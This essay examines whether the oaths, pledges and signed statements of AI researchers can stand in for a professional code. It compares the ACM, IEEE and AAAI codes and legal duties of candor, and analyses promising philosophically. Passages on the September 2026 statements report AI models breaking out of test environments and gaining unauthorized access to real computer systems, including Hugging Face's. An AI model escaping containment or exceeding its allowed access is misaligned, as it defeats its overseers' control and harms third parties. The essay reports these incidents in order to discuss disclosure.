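# Oaths, pledges and declarations by AI researchers as substitutes for a professional code

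## Professional codes and the voluntary texts AI researchers sign instead

People who build or study artificial intelligence (AI) have signed many voluntary texts about their work, including oaths about their own conduct, pledges to avoid particular activities, lists of principles for the whole field, and short public statements, a few of them about human extinction. Doctors also make commitments about their conduct, but they do so within a system that can take away their right to practice. AI researchers have no such system, and the texts they sign partly take the place of a professional code.

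### What makes an occupation a profession

A profession in the strict sense has required training, a licence without which nobody may practise, a governing body that keeps a register of licence holders, and a disciplinary process that can revoke the licence. Medicine has all of these. Strümke, Slavkovik and Madai (2021), in *The social dilemma in artificial intelligence development*, take medicine as their model for AI. They describe a bargain in which society lets the profession run much of its own business, and the profession owes society work that serves the public good.

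A professional code is a set of rules of conduct that a profession's own body adopts and can enforce by disciplining members who break them. According to Anderson, Johnson and colleagues, associations have historically used codes to establish their status as professions, or to regulate their members and so persuade the public that they deserve to govern themselves.

A code can also protect employees who object to their employer's plans. Strümke and colleagues give the example of developers who notice that the hiring tool they are building discriminates against minorities, and that a fix might make it perform worse. They tell their managers, who may ignore them or threaten to replace them. Under a binding code, any qualified replacement would have to refuse the work too. But if the company can hire someone the code does not bind, a developer who refuses loses the job and the company releases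 the tool anyway. For that reason Strümke and colleagues want a mandatory licence for everyone who develops medium- or high-risk AI systems, though they concede that codes may have less effect than they believe.

In 2021, Strümke and colleagues found no broadly accepted professional code for AI developers. In *Do scientists need an AI Hippocratic oath?*, D'Agostino (2022) quoted Valerie Pasquarella, an environmental scientist and visiting researcher at Google, who pointed out that AI researchers, unlike doctors, "do not need a license to practice" and may never meet the people their work affects most.

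### The three codes that already address computing

Computing has codes of ethics that, on paper, partly require people to disclose danger. The most influential comes from the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), an international society of computing scholars and professionals. Its council adopted the current text in June 2018, the first update since 1992.

Several principles of the ACM (2018) code address risk. Under principle 1.2, professionals must report "any signs of system risks" that could lead to harm. If those in charge fail to deal with the danger, it "may be necessary" to blow the whistle, although the principle also warns that careless reporting can itself do harm. Principle 1.3 calls for full disclosure of a system's capabilities, limitations and potential problems "to the appropriate parties". Principle 2.5 calls for extraordinary care over the risks of machine learning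 systems. If nobody can reliably predict a system's future risks, its makers must reassess them frequently "or it should not be deployed". They must also report anything that might result in major risk to "appropriate parties".

The code does not list those parties. An employee would naturally take them to be a manager first and perhaps a regulator later. Principle 1.7, on confidentiality, supports this reading. Professionals must keep an employer's secrets unless they are evidence of a breach of the law, of the organization's rules or of the code, and even then may disclose them only to "appropriate authorities". Principle 2.7 covers the general public, but it is closer to an encouragement to teach than to a duty to warn. Under it, professionals should share technical knowledge and encourage understanding of computing, including its impacts and vulnerabilities, as suits the context and their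 abilities.

The code can also be read as requiring more. Its preamble makes the public good "the paramount consideration", and Don Gotterbarn and Marty Wolf, then co-chairs of ACM's ethics committee, ask readers to take the principles as a whole. A researcher who did so might well conclude that silence about a grave danger breaches the code. But another member could read the same text and reasonably conclude that telling a manager is enough.

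The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a large engineering society, has the blunter clause. In Idaho State University's copy of the *IEEE Code of Ethics*, which includes revisions through June 2020, members agree "to disclose promptly factors that might endanger the public or the environment". The clause does not limit disclosure to "appropriate parties". The same disclosure wording appears in the August 1990 version of the code and in the 2017 version that NCEES's *U.S. Codes of Ethics* (2019) reprints. The 2020 revision kept it and added a promise to protect the privacy of others.

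It is hard to know how far the IEEE clause extends. An engineer who finds a faulty part in a medical device plainly has a "factor" to disclose, but it is unclear whether the term covers a forecast, such as a researcher's private view that there is a fair chance some future AI system will escape human control. Members also agree to be "honest and realistic in stating claims or estimates based on available data", which applies to the estimates they choose to state but leaves open whether they must state any.

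The third code belongs to the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the only one of the three societies devoted to AI. AAAI adapted it from the ACM code, mostly by replacing "computing professional" with "AI professional". The clauses on reporting risk, disclosure, confidentiality and machine learning are otherwise the same. AAAI kept ACM's phrase "appropriate parties" without identifying them, and added no duty specific to the dangers of advanced AI.

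Since 2018 the societies have changed how they enforce and administer their codes more than what the codes say about danger. Wolf's *Annual Report of the Committee on Professional Ethics* for the year to June 2024 lists a new ACM enforcement policy from March 2024 and two explorations with budgets of $5,000 each, one of applying the code to non-members and one of its role in AI ethics. Wolf also offered the committee's help to a presidential task force on the code. At IEEE, new rules that took effect in April 2021 extended the time limit for reporting an ethics violation from two years to five, according to The Institute (2021), the society's member magazine.

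### Why the codes bind few people at AI companies

Frontier AI companies, which train the most capable general AI models, can hire whom they like, and no law requires their researchers to join a professional society. The ACM's code applies to its members, who "agree to abide by the Code," according to Communications of the ACM, the association's magazine. Under IEEE's *Ethical Guidelines & Policies*, every member likewise agrees to its code on joining. A researcher who never joins has not agreed to either code, and a member who finds a code inconvenient can resign. The codes therefore lack the coverage on which Strümke and colleagues' shield depends.

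Members who break a professional code risk losing little that a company researcher needs. The enforcement procedures ACM published in 2022 allowed penalties ranging from a letter of admonishment, through bans from conferences and from ACM publications, to expulsion. A ban on publishing could badly hurt an academic, but a researcher at an AI company who lost ACM membership would keep their job, salary and access to the company's models.

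Those procedures also made it easy for ACM not to act. Complainants normally had 180 days to file. If a case reached the full council, a penalty needed the votes of three-quarters of its members. ACM could also decline a complaint when another organization had "a more substantial interest" in the dispute, as an employer often would. ACM has since revised the procedures, and appeals now go to the ACM Appeals Committee instead of the president, but that change does not widen the code's reach.

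Few people file complaints under the ACM code. In 2023 Communications of the ACM reported that ACM received 5 to 10 a year, of which 2 to 5 fell within the code's scope and came with enough evidence to investigate. ACM received about 100 complaints a year about publications, for problems such as plagiarism. Most outcomes stay confidential, so the public would seldom learn of a finding even if ACM made one about public safety.

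ACM's 1992 code moved the emphasis from monitoring members to educating them, according to an article in Communications of the ACM, so it would be a little unfair to call this a failure of enforcement. Gotterbarn, who led the 2018 revision, said that ACM had disciplined or expelled some members under the 1992 code but that "It didn't happen a lot". In Xconomy's *New Ethics Code Urges Tech Firms and Coders To Avoid Harming Society* (2018), he said the present aim was dialogue with people and companies, and the larger hope was that the code would become part of the industry's "ethical ambience". Researchers can test by experiment whether reading a code changes what a programmer decides.

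The gap between the promise and its enforcement is even wider at IEEE. IEEE's guidance on filing complaints, *What to Know Before Submitting a Report*, excludes "potential, hypothetical, or future issues", submissions that rest on opinion, and matters that involve outside organizations, including members' employers. Suppose a member at an AI company believed that the next model could cause a disaster and told nobody outside the company. On its face, that silence would breach the promise to disclose dangers promptly. But if a colleague reported it, IEEE would very probably reject the complaint, because it would concern a danger that had not yet materialized, rest on somebody's opinion, and involve an employer.

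The societies have done little more for members who keep the promise. The textbook chapter *Engineering Ethics* describes the case of Salvador Castro, a medical electronics engineer at Air-Shields who found a serious design flaw in an infant incubator. The repair was cheap and could have prevented deaths, but the company chose not to make it and fired Castro for threatening to tell the Food and Drug Administration. IEEE's Society on Social Implications of Technology supported Castro after the dismissal. It investigated the case, gave Castro an award in 2001 and promised to file a brief in the lawsuit over the firing. Elden, in *IEEE Ethics*, says that IEEE once stopped all ethics support for members and had not restored it more than twenty years later. Elden edits for a volunteer group that campaigns to bring the support back, so this is a critic's account.

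AAAI requires every member to commit to ethical conduct, and its code is meant to be a basis for "remediation" after violations. The clearest sanction is in a separate AAAI code for conferences and events, under which the harshest penalty a member can face is termination of membership by the Executive Council.

### Oaths, pledges, declarations and signed statements

In *Towards a Code of Ethics for Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Paula Boddington (2017) distinguishes the codes that professional bodies write for their members from statements by prominent people in a field, such as the Asilomar principles on recombinant DNA, which biologists drew up for their own research. Most of the texts AI researchers have signed also come from prominent people, with no professional body behind them. These texts take four forms, defined here by what the signer does because their titles are often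 imprecise.

An **oath** is a solemn promise, spoken or signed, that a person makes about how they will act, usually before witnesses. Strümke and colleagues describe one example, a Hippocratic oath for technologists by Abbas and colleagues. Technologists would sign it publicly online and receive a digital badge for their profiles. They would promise to understand the ethical implications of technology, to tell the truth and to act responsibly.

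A **pledge** is a public promise by a person or company to do or not do a specific thing. Signers of the Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge promise to take no part in developing weapons that autonomously choose and kill human targets. D'Agostino reported that 3,806 individuals and 274 companies and organizations had signed it by June 2022. The pledge also includes an appeal to governments, so one document can mix two forms.

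A **declaration of principles** is a list of norms that signers endorse for a whole field, without each promising particular acts. The best-known case is the Asilomar AI Principles, published in 2017 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with existential threats from advanced AI. Under the fifth principle, teams that develop AI "should actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards". A signer who later cuts corners has fallen short of a norm they endorsed, but has less clearly broken a promise, because the principle describes what teams should do rather than what the signer will do.

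A **signed statement** is a text whose signers assert a belief or call on others to act. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, released a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Its signers endorsed that view without committing to any action.

A **voluntary commitment** is any oath, pledge or declaration that no law requires. These texts differ mainly in whether the signer promises anything and whether anyone can enforce it.

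| Text | Does the signer promise anything? | Can anyone enforce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Code of a licensed profession, such as medicine | Yes, as a condition of practice | Yes, up to loss of the licence |
| ACM, IEEE or AAAI code | Yes, on joining | The society can, against members only, up to expulsion |
| Oath | Yes, about his or her own conduct, often in broad terms | No disciplinary body; witnesses can reproach |
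| Pledge | Yes, a stated act or abstention | Usually nobody, though the law can sometimes hold a company to its public promises |
| Declaration of principles | No, the signer endorses norms for the field | Nobody |
| Signed statement | No, the signer asserts a belief or calls on others | There is nothing to enforce |

Neither feature determines what a text covers. A researcher could sincerely swear to act responsibly and never mention a private belief that the work might end in disaster. Another could sign a statement on extinction, which does tell the public something, but have no obligation to say more if the danger looks worse a year later. Many of the people best placed to judge catastrophic risk, meaning the chance that AI causes mass death or comparable damage, have signed at least one of these texts. Do any of the texts oblige them to tell the public what they believe about that risk?

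## What a duty of candor about catastrophic risk would require

A duty of candor is an obligation to tell certain people what one knows or believes on a matter, even if they do not ask. That goes well beyond ordinary honesty. A researcher could spend a whole career without lying and still tell the public nothing about catastrophic risk. Candor has four steps, each more demanding than the one before:

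1. Not stating falsehoods. A researcher at this step can still keep quiet, or say something true and empty.
2. Not misleading by selection. The researcher also avoids picking true statements that will lead listeners to a false conclusion.
3. Answering truthfully when asked. "No comment" is no longer good enough.
4. Volunteering what one believes, before anyone asks.

Suppose a researcher privately puts the chance that AI kills everyone at 10 percent, but tells a reporter only that the company "takes safety seriously". The remark may well be true, since the company may have a large safety team and delay products when tests go badly. But the reporter will probably conclude that someone close to the work is not very worried, which is false, and the researcher could have foreseen that. So the remark passes the first step but fails the second. If the reporter had asked how likely a catastrophe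 was, the remark would also fail the third step, because the researcher would have answered a question about risk with a comment about the company.

If the reporter only wanted to know how the company schedules its tests, the remark might not mislead anyone. The researcher could also have said "I don't discuss my views on risk", which is unhelpful but not misleading. A duty that stopped at the second step would therefore give worried researchers a reason to say nothing.

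### Facts and beliefs

Some of what a researcher may disclose is factual, such as test results and incidents. In the summer of 2026, as PBS reported, OpenAI and Anthropic announced about a week apart that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. Outsiders can check an announcement like that. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) identifies the AI company Hugging Face as one target, and Hugging Face has its own records of what happened to its systems.

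A researcher's estimate of the probability of extinction is a belief, and no outside record can confirm it. The researcher may be sincere and wrong, or insincere. Companies usually control the facts, but the belief is the researcher's own, even if it rests partly on confidential results. Some statements fall between fact and belief, such as "We have no plan for controlling the next system." This is a judgment, but colleagues who know the research could confirm or dispute it.

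### What lawyers, hospitals and officials must disclose

Existing duties of candor are much narrower than a duty to tell the public what you believe. They differ from it in whom they bind, what those people must say, to whom, when, and what happens if they don't say it.

Lawyers in the United States owe candor to the court. States adapt the American Bar Association's model Rule 3.3, and the Nebraska Judicial Branch publishes Nebraska's version, with official comments, as *§ 3-503.3. Candor toward the tribunal*. Health and care providers in England owe candor to patients under Regulation 20, which their regulator, the Care Quality Commission, reprints in *Regulations for service providers and managers*. A bill now before the UK Parliament would create a similar duty for public officials. The Ministry of Justice's *Public Office (Accountability) Bill Explanatory Notes* (2026) describe the bill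 as it reached the House of Lords in July.

| | Lawyers (Rule 3.3) | English health providers (Regulation 20) | UK public officials (bill, not yet law) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom does it bind? | Lawyers representing a client before a court or other tribunal | Registered providers and their registered managers | Public authorities and officials, and some private companies |
| What must they say? | Corrections of their own false statements, adverse law the other side missed, and, if necessary, that evidence they offered was false | All the facts they know about an incident that harmed a patient, with an apology | Whatever is relevant to an official inquiry |
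| To whom? | The court | The patient, or a person acting for the patient | The inquiry, inquest or investigation |
| When? | Until the proceeding ends | As soon as reasonably practicable after learning of the incident | As soon as reasonably practicable after learning of the inquiry, then as it directs |
| What follows if they don't? | Professional discipline | The regulator acts against the provider | Up to two years in prison, if they meant to impede the inquiry or, in some cases, were reckless |

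A lawyer's duty of candor can override client confidentiality. If a client lies on the witness stand, the lawyer must first urge the client in private to correct the lie. If that fails, and withdrawing from the case would not undo the damage, the lawyer must tell the court, even if doing so reveals a confidence. Otherwise, according to the Nebraska comments, a client could insist on silence and so force the lawyer to take part in a fraud. Not every jurisdiction goes this far. In Washington, according to the D.C. Bar, lawyers need not correct their own earlier false statement if the correction would reveal a protected confidence. Lawyers can also face discipline for false statements they make to a tribunal as a party or a witness, according to *II. Candor in Context*, a chapter of an ABA book.

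The rule is strictest when the judge hears from only one side, as when a lawyer asks for an emergency order before the opponent can respond. The lawyer must then tell the judge every material fact, including those that hurt the client. The chapter *IV. Candor in Ex Parte Proceedings* describes the judge in this situation as "wholly dependent on the lawyer" for the facts. The public is in much the same position with a company's unreleased AI models, because no opposing side has examined them. This is a good argument for requiring someone at the company to volunteer information.

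The lawyer's duty of candor under Rule 3.3 is a weaker argument for requiring AI researchers to volunteer their beliefs. A lawyer at a one-sided hearing must give the judge facts, but does not have to say how strong the client's case is. The ban on false evidence applies only when the lawyer *knows* the evidence is false, so a lawyer who reasonably believes it is false may still present it. The rule would give little guidance to a researcher who thinks there is a one-in-ten chance of disaster.

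England imposed a statutory duty of candor on health care providers after softer rules had failed. Until 2014, according to CQC's *Regulation 20* (2022), providers had no legal duty to share information with the people they had harmed, although a professional duty of candor and a clause in the standard National Health Service (NHS) contract already existed. In 2013 the Francis Inquiry into serious failings at the Mid Staffordshire NHS trust found that "for all the fine words printed and spoken about candour", institutions under pressure preferred concealment, and it recommended adding a statutory duty to the existing ones. This history gives little reason to trust voluntary texts, since English clinicians already had an enforceable professional code, which AI researchers lack, and the inquiry still thought it was not enough.

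Regulation 20 contains a general duty to be open with patients about their care, but its detailed requirements apply only after a "notifiable safety incident". The incident must be unintended or unexpected, must happen during regulated care, and must have caused death or significant harm, or be capable of causing harm that appears later. It can qualify even if nobody was at fault. For example, CQC counts a severe reaction to a dentist's gloves in a child with an unknown latex allergy. A patient's death from a stroke after a heart operation that went exactly to plan does not count, and neither do near misses.

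For catastrophic risk, a duty like this would apply too late. Under an AI version, a company whose model broke into another firm's computers would have to tell that firm promptly and apologize. It would not have to tell anyone about a model that almost escaped, or about its researchers' fears for the next one. Even for the incidents it covers, the duty has worked unevenly. In the *Findings of the call for evidence on the statutory duty of candour*, the UK government lists inconsistent understanding and a lack of training among the problems. CQC enforces the duty against providers, not individual professionals, so a doctor who stays silent answers to a separate professional regulator.

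The UK bill is known as the Hillsborough Law, after the 1989 stadium disaster in Sheffield, whose victims' families spent years trying to establish what happened. It would require officials to volunteer relevant information, correct errors, and help inquiries without favoring their own position. The duty could apply to private companies that had health and safety responsibilities in an incident or supplied a service to a public body. The Ministry of Justice gives the example of a contractor whose defective software harms the public, as in the Post Office Horizon scandal. The duty could presumably also cover an AI company that sold a model to a government department, but only once an inquiry was under way.

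The bill would also make it an offence for an official to mislead the public deliberately or recklessly, in a way the official knew or should have known was seriously improper. The offence covers only the first two steps of candor, and it would not apply to AI researchers at private companies. Public authorities would separately have to adopt codes of ethics stating that staff are expected to be candid and setting out the disciplinary consequences if they are not.

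Markson (2026) reported in *Duty of candour* that MPs approved the bill in July 2026 after delays over how it should treat the intelligence services. On November 26, the UK Parliament's *Public Office (Accountability) Bill* page still showed it in the House of Lords, in a version dated October 21. ExecProsec's campaign page, *Include all lawmakers under the Hillsborough Law*, lists the next vote for December 7. The campaigners object that the offence of misleading the public leaves out MPs and peers.

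### The statements of September 2026

Jacob Coxon announced his resignation on X on September 8, 2026, after three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote that the people building AI believe "it could kill us all by the end of the decade". Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) also quotes his charge that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" while admitting fear in private.

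Two people who still worked at Anthropic backed Coxon. Evan Hubinger leads the company's research on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what their developers intend. He wrote that Coxon was correct, and put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and was not clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team and said he was writing in a personal capacity, added that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are".

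All three reached the fourth step, though what they volunteered differed quite a lot. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* calls Hubinger's figure "unprompted", which is fair, though it obviously came in response to a colleague's resignation.

Coxon said that neither company was acting responsibly, but his most striking sentence reported other people's beliefs. It is also vague, because "could" fits a probability of 1 percent as well as one of 50. He revealed no hidden incident, and in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but feared that pressure to race would lead companies to cut corners. His charge about executives is more serious, because he accuses them of doing what the researcher in the example did to the reporter. But he named nobody, and he told Axios that serious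 leaders in the industry were "on record" about the potential for human extinction. Both could be true of an executive who is frank in one interview and soothing in the next, but it is hard to tell without names and dates.

Hubinger came closest to meeting a duty to volunteer beliefs. He gave his own figure, a time period, an assessment of the research and a point in his employer's favor. But his figure, "more than 10 percent," has no upper limit, and he did not explain how he reached it.

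Marks mostly described his colleagues. An anonymous staff survey could test his claim about seniority. If he is right, the people who most often speak for these companies have the most worry to disclose. He also mentioned some facts, including that models had hacked their way out of secure test environments.

None of them clearly breached a duty by not speaking sooner. Neither Rule 3.3 nor Regulation 20 covers AI researchers. The ACM code would at most have required a member to report to the "appropriate parties", and by Marks's account their superiors were already more worried than they were. The IEEE promise to disclose dangers to the public comes closer to applying, but it binds only members and may not cover forecasts. California bars frontier AI companies from misleading the public about catastrophic risk, but that ban does not require employees to speak.

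Silence alone breaches only the fourth step, the duty to volunteer beliefs. If any of the three had held these views for a year and told nobody outside the company, they would have breached that duty. The public would still have had some evidence of such concerns. Nolan cites a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts in which the typical machine learning researcher gave a 5 percent chance of extinction or something similarly severe, and 10 percent when the question was about losing control of advanced AI. The September posts showed that people in charge of safety work at a leading company were at least as pessimistic and were willing to say so under their own names.

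### Whether researchers should have to volunteer beliefs

One objection is that nobody knows the true probability, so forcing people to announce one would achieve little. The Next Web points out that Hubinger's figure is a personal estimate of an unprecedented event, not a measurement, and that some serious researchers put the risk at effectively zero. Even Axios, which urged readers to take the warnings seriously, called them "impossible to validate or appraise".

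But uncertainty counts just as much against confident reassurance, and without researchers' estimates the public has to rely on what companies choose to say. Regulation 20 has a sensible way of handling incomplete knowledge. The provider gives an account that is true to the best of its knowledge at the time, says what further enquiries it thinks appropriate, and later reports the results. A researcher could likewise give a range, the reasons for it and the evidence that would change it.

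Enforcement is a harder problem. If a researcher publicly puts the risk of catastrophe at 1 percent but believes it is 10 percent, nobody can prove it unless the researcher has told someone else. An investigator could compare public statements with internal messages, much as a lawyer's knowledge of a falsehood can be inferred from the circumstances. But researchers would soon stop writing their estimates down. That would be a loss, because companies make better decisions about risk when staff argue about it frankly.

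Critics also say that these statements alarm people without informing them. A reporter at Fortune (2026) complained that such posts leave the public "unsettled, anxious, and unsure what to do next". The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, called the rhetoric "deranged". He thinks the real worry is a narrow class of AI agents that have hacking tools and few safeguards and run for days without supervision. He also thinks companies should stop racing to make these agents more powerful.

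Newport probably misreads Hubinger, who was writing about superintelligence, which Newport does not believe such agents can reach on their own. But Newport is right that the warning is vague. A reader cannot learn from "AI could kill all humans" which systems are dangerous, or how. The remedy is to disclose the relevant facts along with the belief, including facts that count against it. Newport, for example, cites an OpenAI scan of tens of millions of records of coding agents at work that found no high-severity incidents. A reader weighing Hubinger's 10 percent would want to know about both that scan and the break-ins over the summer.

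Leaving disclosure to individual conscience can mislead people too, because the researchers who speak up are unrepresentative. Some feel unusually strongly, and some have less to lose. Critics suspect the companies of playing up the danger to raise their valuations or to attract regulation that suits them. Coxon answered that he had left before any of his Anthropic equity vested, though he still held equity in OpenAI. If every researcher had to give an estimate, the public would also hear from colleagues who put the risk at a tenth of a percent. This is probably the best reason to prefer a general duty to occasional posts on X.

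A duty of candor could also conflict with confidentiality. A researcher's estimate may rest on tests of an unreleased model, which an employment contract may forbid them to discuss. A number alone reveals little, and Hubinger published one without describing any confidential result. But the number is hard to check without the supporting evidence, which is what a company most wants to keep secret.

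Lawyers and the drafters of the UK bill deal with this by choosing who hears the secret. A lawyer reveals a client's lie to the court, which may not need to tell anyone else. Under the bill, an intelligence officer with protected information would give it to the head of the service, who would normally pass it to the inquiry. AI researchers could publish their estimates and give the confidential reasons to a regulator.

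A regulator could also remove much of the need to volunteer concerns by asking every senior researcher at a frontier AI company each year how likely a catastrophe is, over what period, and on what evidence. Researchers would then not have to decide when a private worry had become serious enough to announce. They would only have to answer truthfully, which is the third step. Annual questions would miss a danger that somebody noticed a week after answering, so a narrower duty to volunteer urgent facts would still be necessary.

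## How an oath, a promise or a signature creates an obligation

The legal duties of candor that apply in courts and hospitals do not cover AI researchers, but a researcher could take on a similar duty by promising to be candid. Whether signing an oath, a pledge or a statement creates that duty depends on what kind of act the signing is and who can hold the signer to it.

### Asserting, promising, vowing and swearing

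The philosophers J. L. Austin and John Searle classed promising as a speech act, something a person does by speaking. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008), Austin thought that a person promises just by saying the right words in the right conditions, whereas persuading also requires a change in the listener. Austin and Searle both thought the words depend on a shared practice of promising. Seana Shiffrin doubts that promises get their moral force from convention, but accepts that convention helps determine which words and gestures create a commitment. A signature can be such a gesture, depending on the text above it.

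An assertion commits a person to less than a promise does. Owens (2006), in *A simple theory of promising*, imagines a friend who has hired a coach to take people to a demonstration on Saturday and wants to know whether to keep you a seat. If you predict that you will come, you owe the friend a sincere answer, reasonable grounds for it, and a warning if you change your mind, but you don't owe your attendance. The same is true if you announce that you have decided to come. If you promise to come, you have to go unless the friend lets you off, even if you give a warning.

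People can accidentally take on the duties that come with making an assertion. Someone who makes wild claims to a skeptical audience is still responsible if more trusting people overhear and act on them. Owens thinks nobody can promise by accident, because promising means communicating an intention to bind oneself. Suppose a man attends what he thinks is a wedding rehearsal, with a former girlfriend standing in for the bride, and the ceremony turns out to be real. Surely he may still marry the woman he loves the next day. The legal scholar Patrick Atiyah disagreed, holding that people make a valid promise whenever their behavior reasonably indicates that they mean to bind themselves. The dispute matters for AI oaths, pledges and declarations because a signer may only mean to show support while readers take the signature as a commitment.

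Speakers can also decline to promise. "I've decided to come, but I'm not promising" is clear, and a friend can still plan on it. "I'll be there, but don't take my word for it" is puzzling, unless the speaker means to weaken the claim.

Philosophers traditionally understood vows and oaths in religious terms. Thomas Aquinas defined a vow as a promise to God, and an oath as calling God to witness what one says. In a declaratory oath, the speaker swears that something is or was true, and in a promissory oath, the speaker swears to do something. An oath of candor would be a promissory oath about future assertions, like the one a witness takes before testifying.

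Without God as witness, an oath needs some other support. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon suggested that people who swear by something they treasure, such as the memory of a loved one, claim to be as sincere as they are devoted to it. Modern professional oaths rely more on ceremony and publicity. They usually carry more weight than a promise, cover a whole role instead of a single act, and last for years. They also remain binding when the people a professional serves behave badly. A researcher under such an oath would have to keep warning the public even if it had ignored the last warning.

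*Contract as Vow or Oath* (Leib, 2024) surveys oaths and vows from ancient China to Rome. People typically took them in exchange for something and guaranteed them with a sanction backed by an authority. The earliest oaths were curses that would fall on the swearer if the words proved false. An AI researcher who stakes only their reputation on an oath offers a much weaker guarantee.

### Why promises bind

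Suppose Ana promises Ben a lift home. Why must she drive him?

Scanlon bases the obligation on the expectation Ana created. Under his Principle F, Ana must drive Ben if she deliberately led him to expect a lift, knew he wanted to be sure of it, meant to assure him, and had good reason to think she had succeeded. Each must also know all this about the other. Even then, Ben can release her, or a special justification can excuse her. Breaking the promise is wrong for much the same reason that deceiving him would be. If these conditions are not met, Ana may still have weaker duties to take care not to create false expectations and to warn Ben if he stands to lose by relying on her.

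Critics say this is circular, since Ben expects the lift because Ana has an obligation, and she has the obligation because he expects the lift. The account also has trouble explaining why unreliable people are bound by their promises. Scanlon discusses a friend who has broken so many promises that a lender expects nothing back, yet the friend surely still owes the money. It would be similarly odd if an AI company could escape its promises by breaking so many that nobody believed the next one.

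On Owens's account, Ana's promise gives Ben, the promisee, authority over whether she has to drive. He can insist, for good reasons or bad, or release her. Owens argues that people want this authority for its own sake, as well as the information that comes with a promise. A prediction can be just as informative, but it does not oblige the speaker to make it come true. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart similarly described the promisee as having "a temporary authority or sovereignty" over the promiser in the matter.

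Joseph Raz, another legal philosopher, justified the power to promise by its value to people who want to shape their lives and cooperate. He added that a promise gives the promiser both a reason to act and a reason to disregard most considerations against acting. A researcher who had promised candor should not consider how a frank answer would affect the company's share price.

A promisee has to accept this authority. Roth points out in *Intention, Expectation, and Promissory Obligation* that it comes with a responsibility to release the promiser when appropriate, which not everyone wants.

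### An oath sworn to "humanity"

If a researcher swears to humanity to report any grave danger from AI, humanity cannot accept the promise as Ben did, and nobody can release the researcher on humanity's behalf.

On Scanlon's account, an oath to humanity sworn in private creates no promissory obligation to anyone. A published one creates none to most people, because they never hear of it and so expect nothing. But some readers, such as a journalist, might want to know whether the researcher will speak up when it matters. If the researcher published the oath to reassure such readers, and both sides understand this, Principle F could apply, and the oath would then work as a promise to them.

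Owens's account raises harder problems. He says silence usually counts as acceptance, because a promise is normally a benefit, but people who have not heard of an oath can hardly accept it by staying silent. The philosopher Hallie Liberto has argued that acceptance can come after the obligation begins, which would allow for promisees who are absent or not yet specified. Members of the public could then accept the oath when they learned of it.

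That would still leave open who could release the researcher from the oath. If any one person could, a friendly colleague could cancel it, but if everyone on Earth had to agree, the oath would in practice be permanent. Owens doubts that promises work normally when nobody can release the person who made them. He imagines a smoker who asks the only tobacconist in town to promise never to sell him cigarettes, whatever he says later. When the smoker comes back begging for a pack, it is hard to say whether selling him one would wrong him. A researcher who had sworn to publish every grave danger would face a similar puzzle if an elected government later asked for silence about one.

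A proxy might be able to accept a promise on humanity's behalf. Parents, for example, can accept a promise for a small child because they are already responsible for the child. AI researchers have no such standing to accept promises for humanity, and if they did, they could presumably release themselves too. Thomas Hobbes made this objection to promises to oneself: "he that can bind, can release". A regulator or a parliamentary committee would be a better proxy. If an oath named one as the promisee, that body could demand that the researcher keep the oath and could grant exceptions.

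Other philosophers think an oath can bind without a promisee. Fruh (2019), in *Promising's Neglected Siblings*, argues that a theory of promising should also cover oaths and vows, and that Scanlon's account is hard to extend to them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Fruh treats an oath as a separate kind of voluntary obligation that the swearer owes to no particular recipient.

Liberman (2020), in *The Mental States First Theory of Promising*, offers an explanation of how an oath might create an obligation, although the theory is mainly about promises. In this theory, a person who promises expresses a resolution, which is an intention firm enough to withstand temptation and better offers. Anyone who publicly expresses a resolution becomes committed to acting on it, even if they were insincere. A researcher who swears to warn humanity and then says nothing therefore fails by a standard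 he or she announced. But Liberman holds that a promise also requires acceptance. Someone who announces a resolution to run a marathon has not promised the listeners anything, so they cannot claim to have been wronged if that person doesn't run.

John Rawls's account of promising offers another explanation of how an oath can bind without a single promisee. Rawls thought that people who voluntarily take the benefits of a fair practice must do their part under its rules. A researcher who gains the public's trust by swearing an oath and then hides a danger free-rides on others who swore sincerely. Scanlon objected that breaking a promise mainly wrongs the disappointed promisee, which practice-based accounts miss. This objection is much weaker for an oath to humanity, which has no single promisee to disappoint.

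Leib thinks philosophers exaggerate how often oaths lack anyone with a claim, and cites marriage vows and oaths of office. These are good counterexamples, but an oath to humanity has no equivalent of the spouse who is present to accept the vow or the state that can remove an official from office.

### The argument from a signer's promise

The case for saying that a signer has promised candor can be set out in four premises and a conclusion:

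1. The signer undertook something freely.
2. What the signer undertook includes telling the public about grave risk.
3. Someone is entitled to rely on the undertaking.
4. No stronger duty overrides it.
5. So the signer has a duty of candor.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true, so a signer who denies having the duty must reject at least one of them.

A signer might deny having acted freely, since a junior researcher whose whole team is signing an oath, for example, may feel unable to refuse. Saprai's *Promising Under Duress* (2019) describes the dominant view that a coerced promise gives the coercer no right to performance and the victim no new reason to perform. Shiffrin partly disagrees, and thinks a coerced promise can still change what the victim ought to do if the victim proposed it.

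However, awkwardness at work is far from coercion, and people make plenty of binding promises under mild pressure. Even a compulsory oath can leave some choice. Senior executives in Dutch finance have had to swear one since 2010, but they can choose another career. A signer who later learns something about AI that nobody could have foreseen is also still bound, because people can bind themselves without knowing everything the promise will involve. Someone who agrees to look after a friend's dog still has to do it if the dog falls ill.

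The premise about what was promised is usually the weakest. A promise "to tell the truth" most naturally means that the signer will not lie, which is only the lowest level of candor. A promise "to act responsibly" could cover disclosure, but a signer might sincerely think it responsible to tell a manager and nobody else. If Owens is right that people make only the promises they mean to make, that signer has not promised to tell the public anything.

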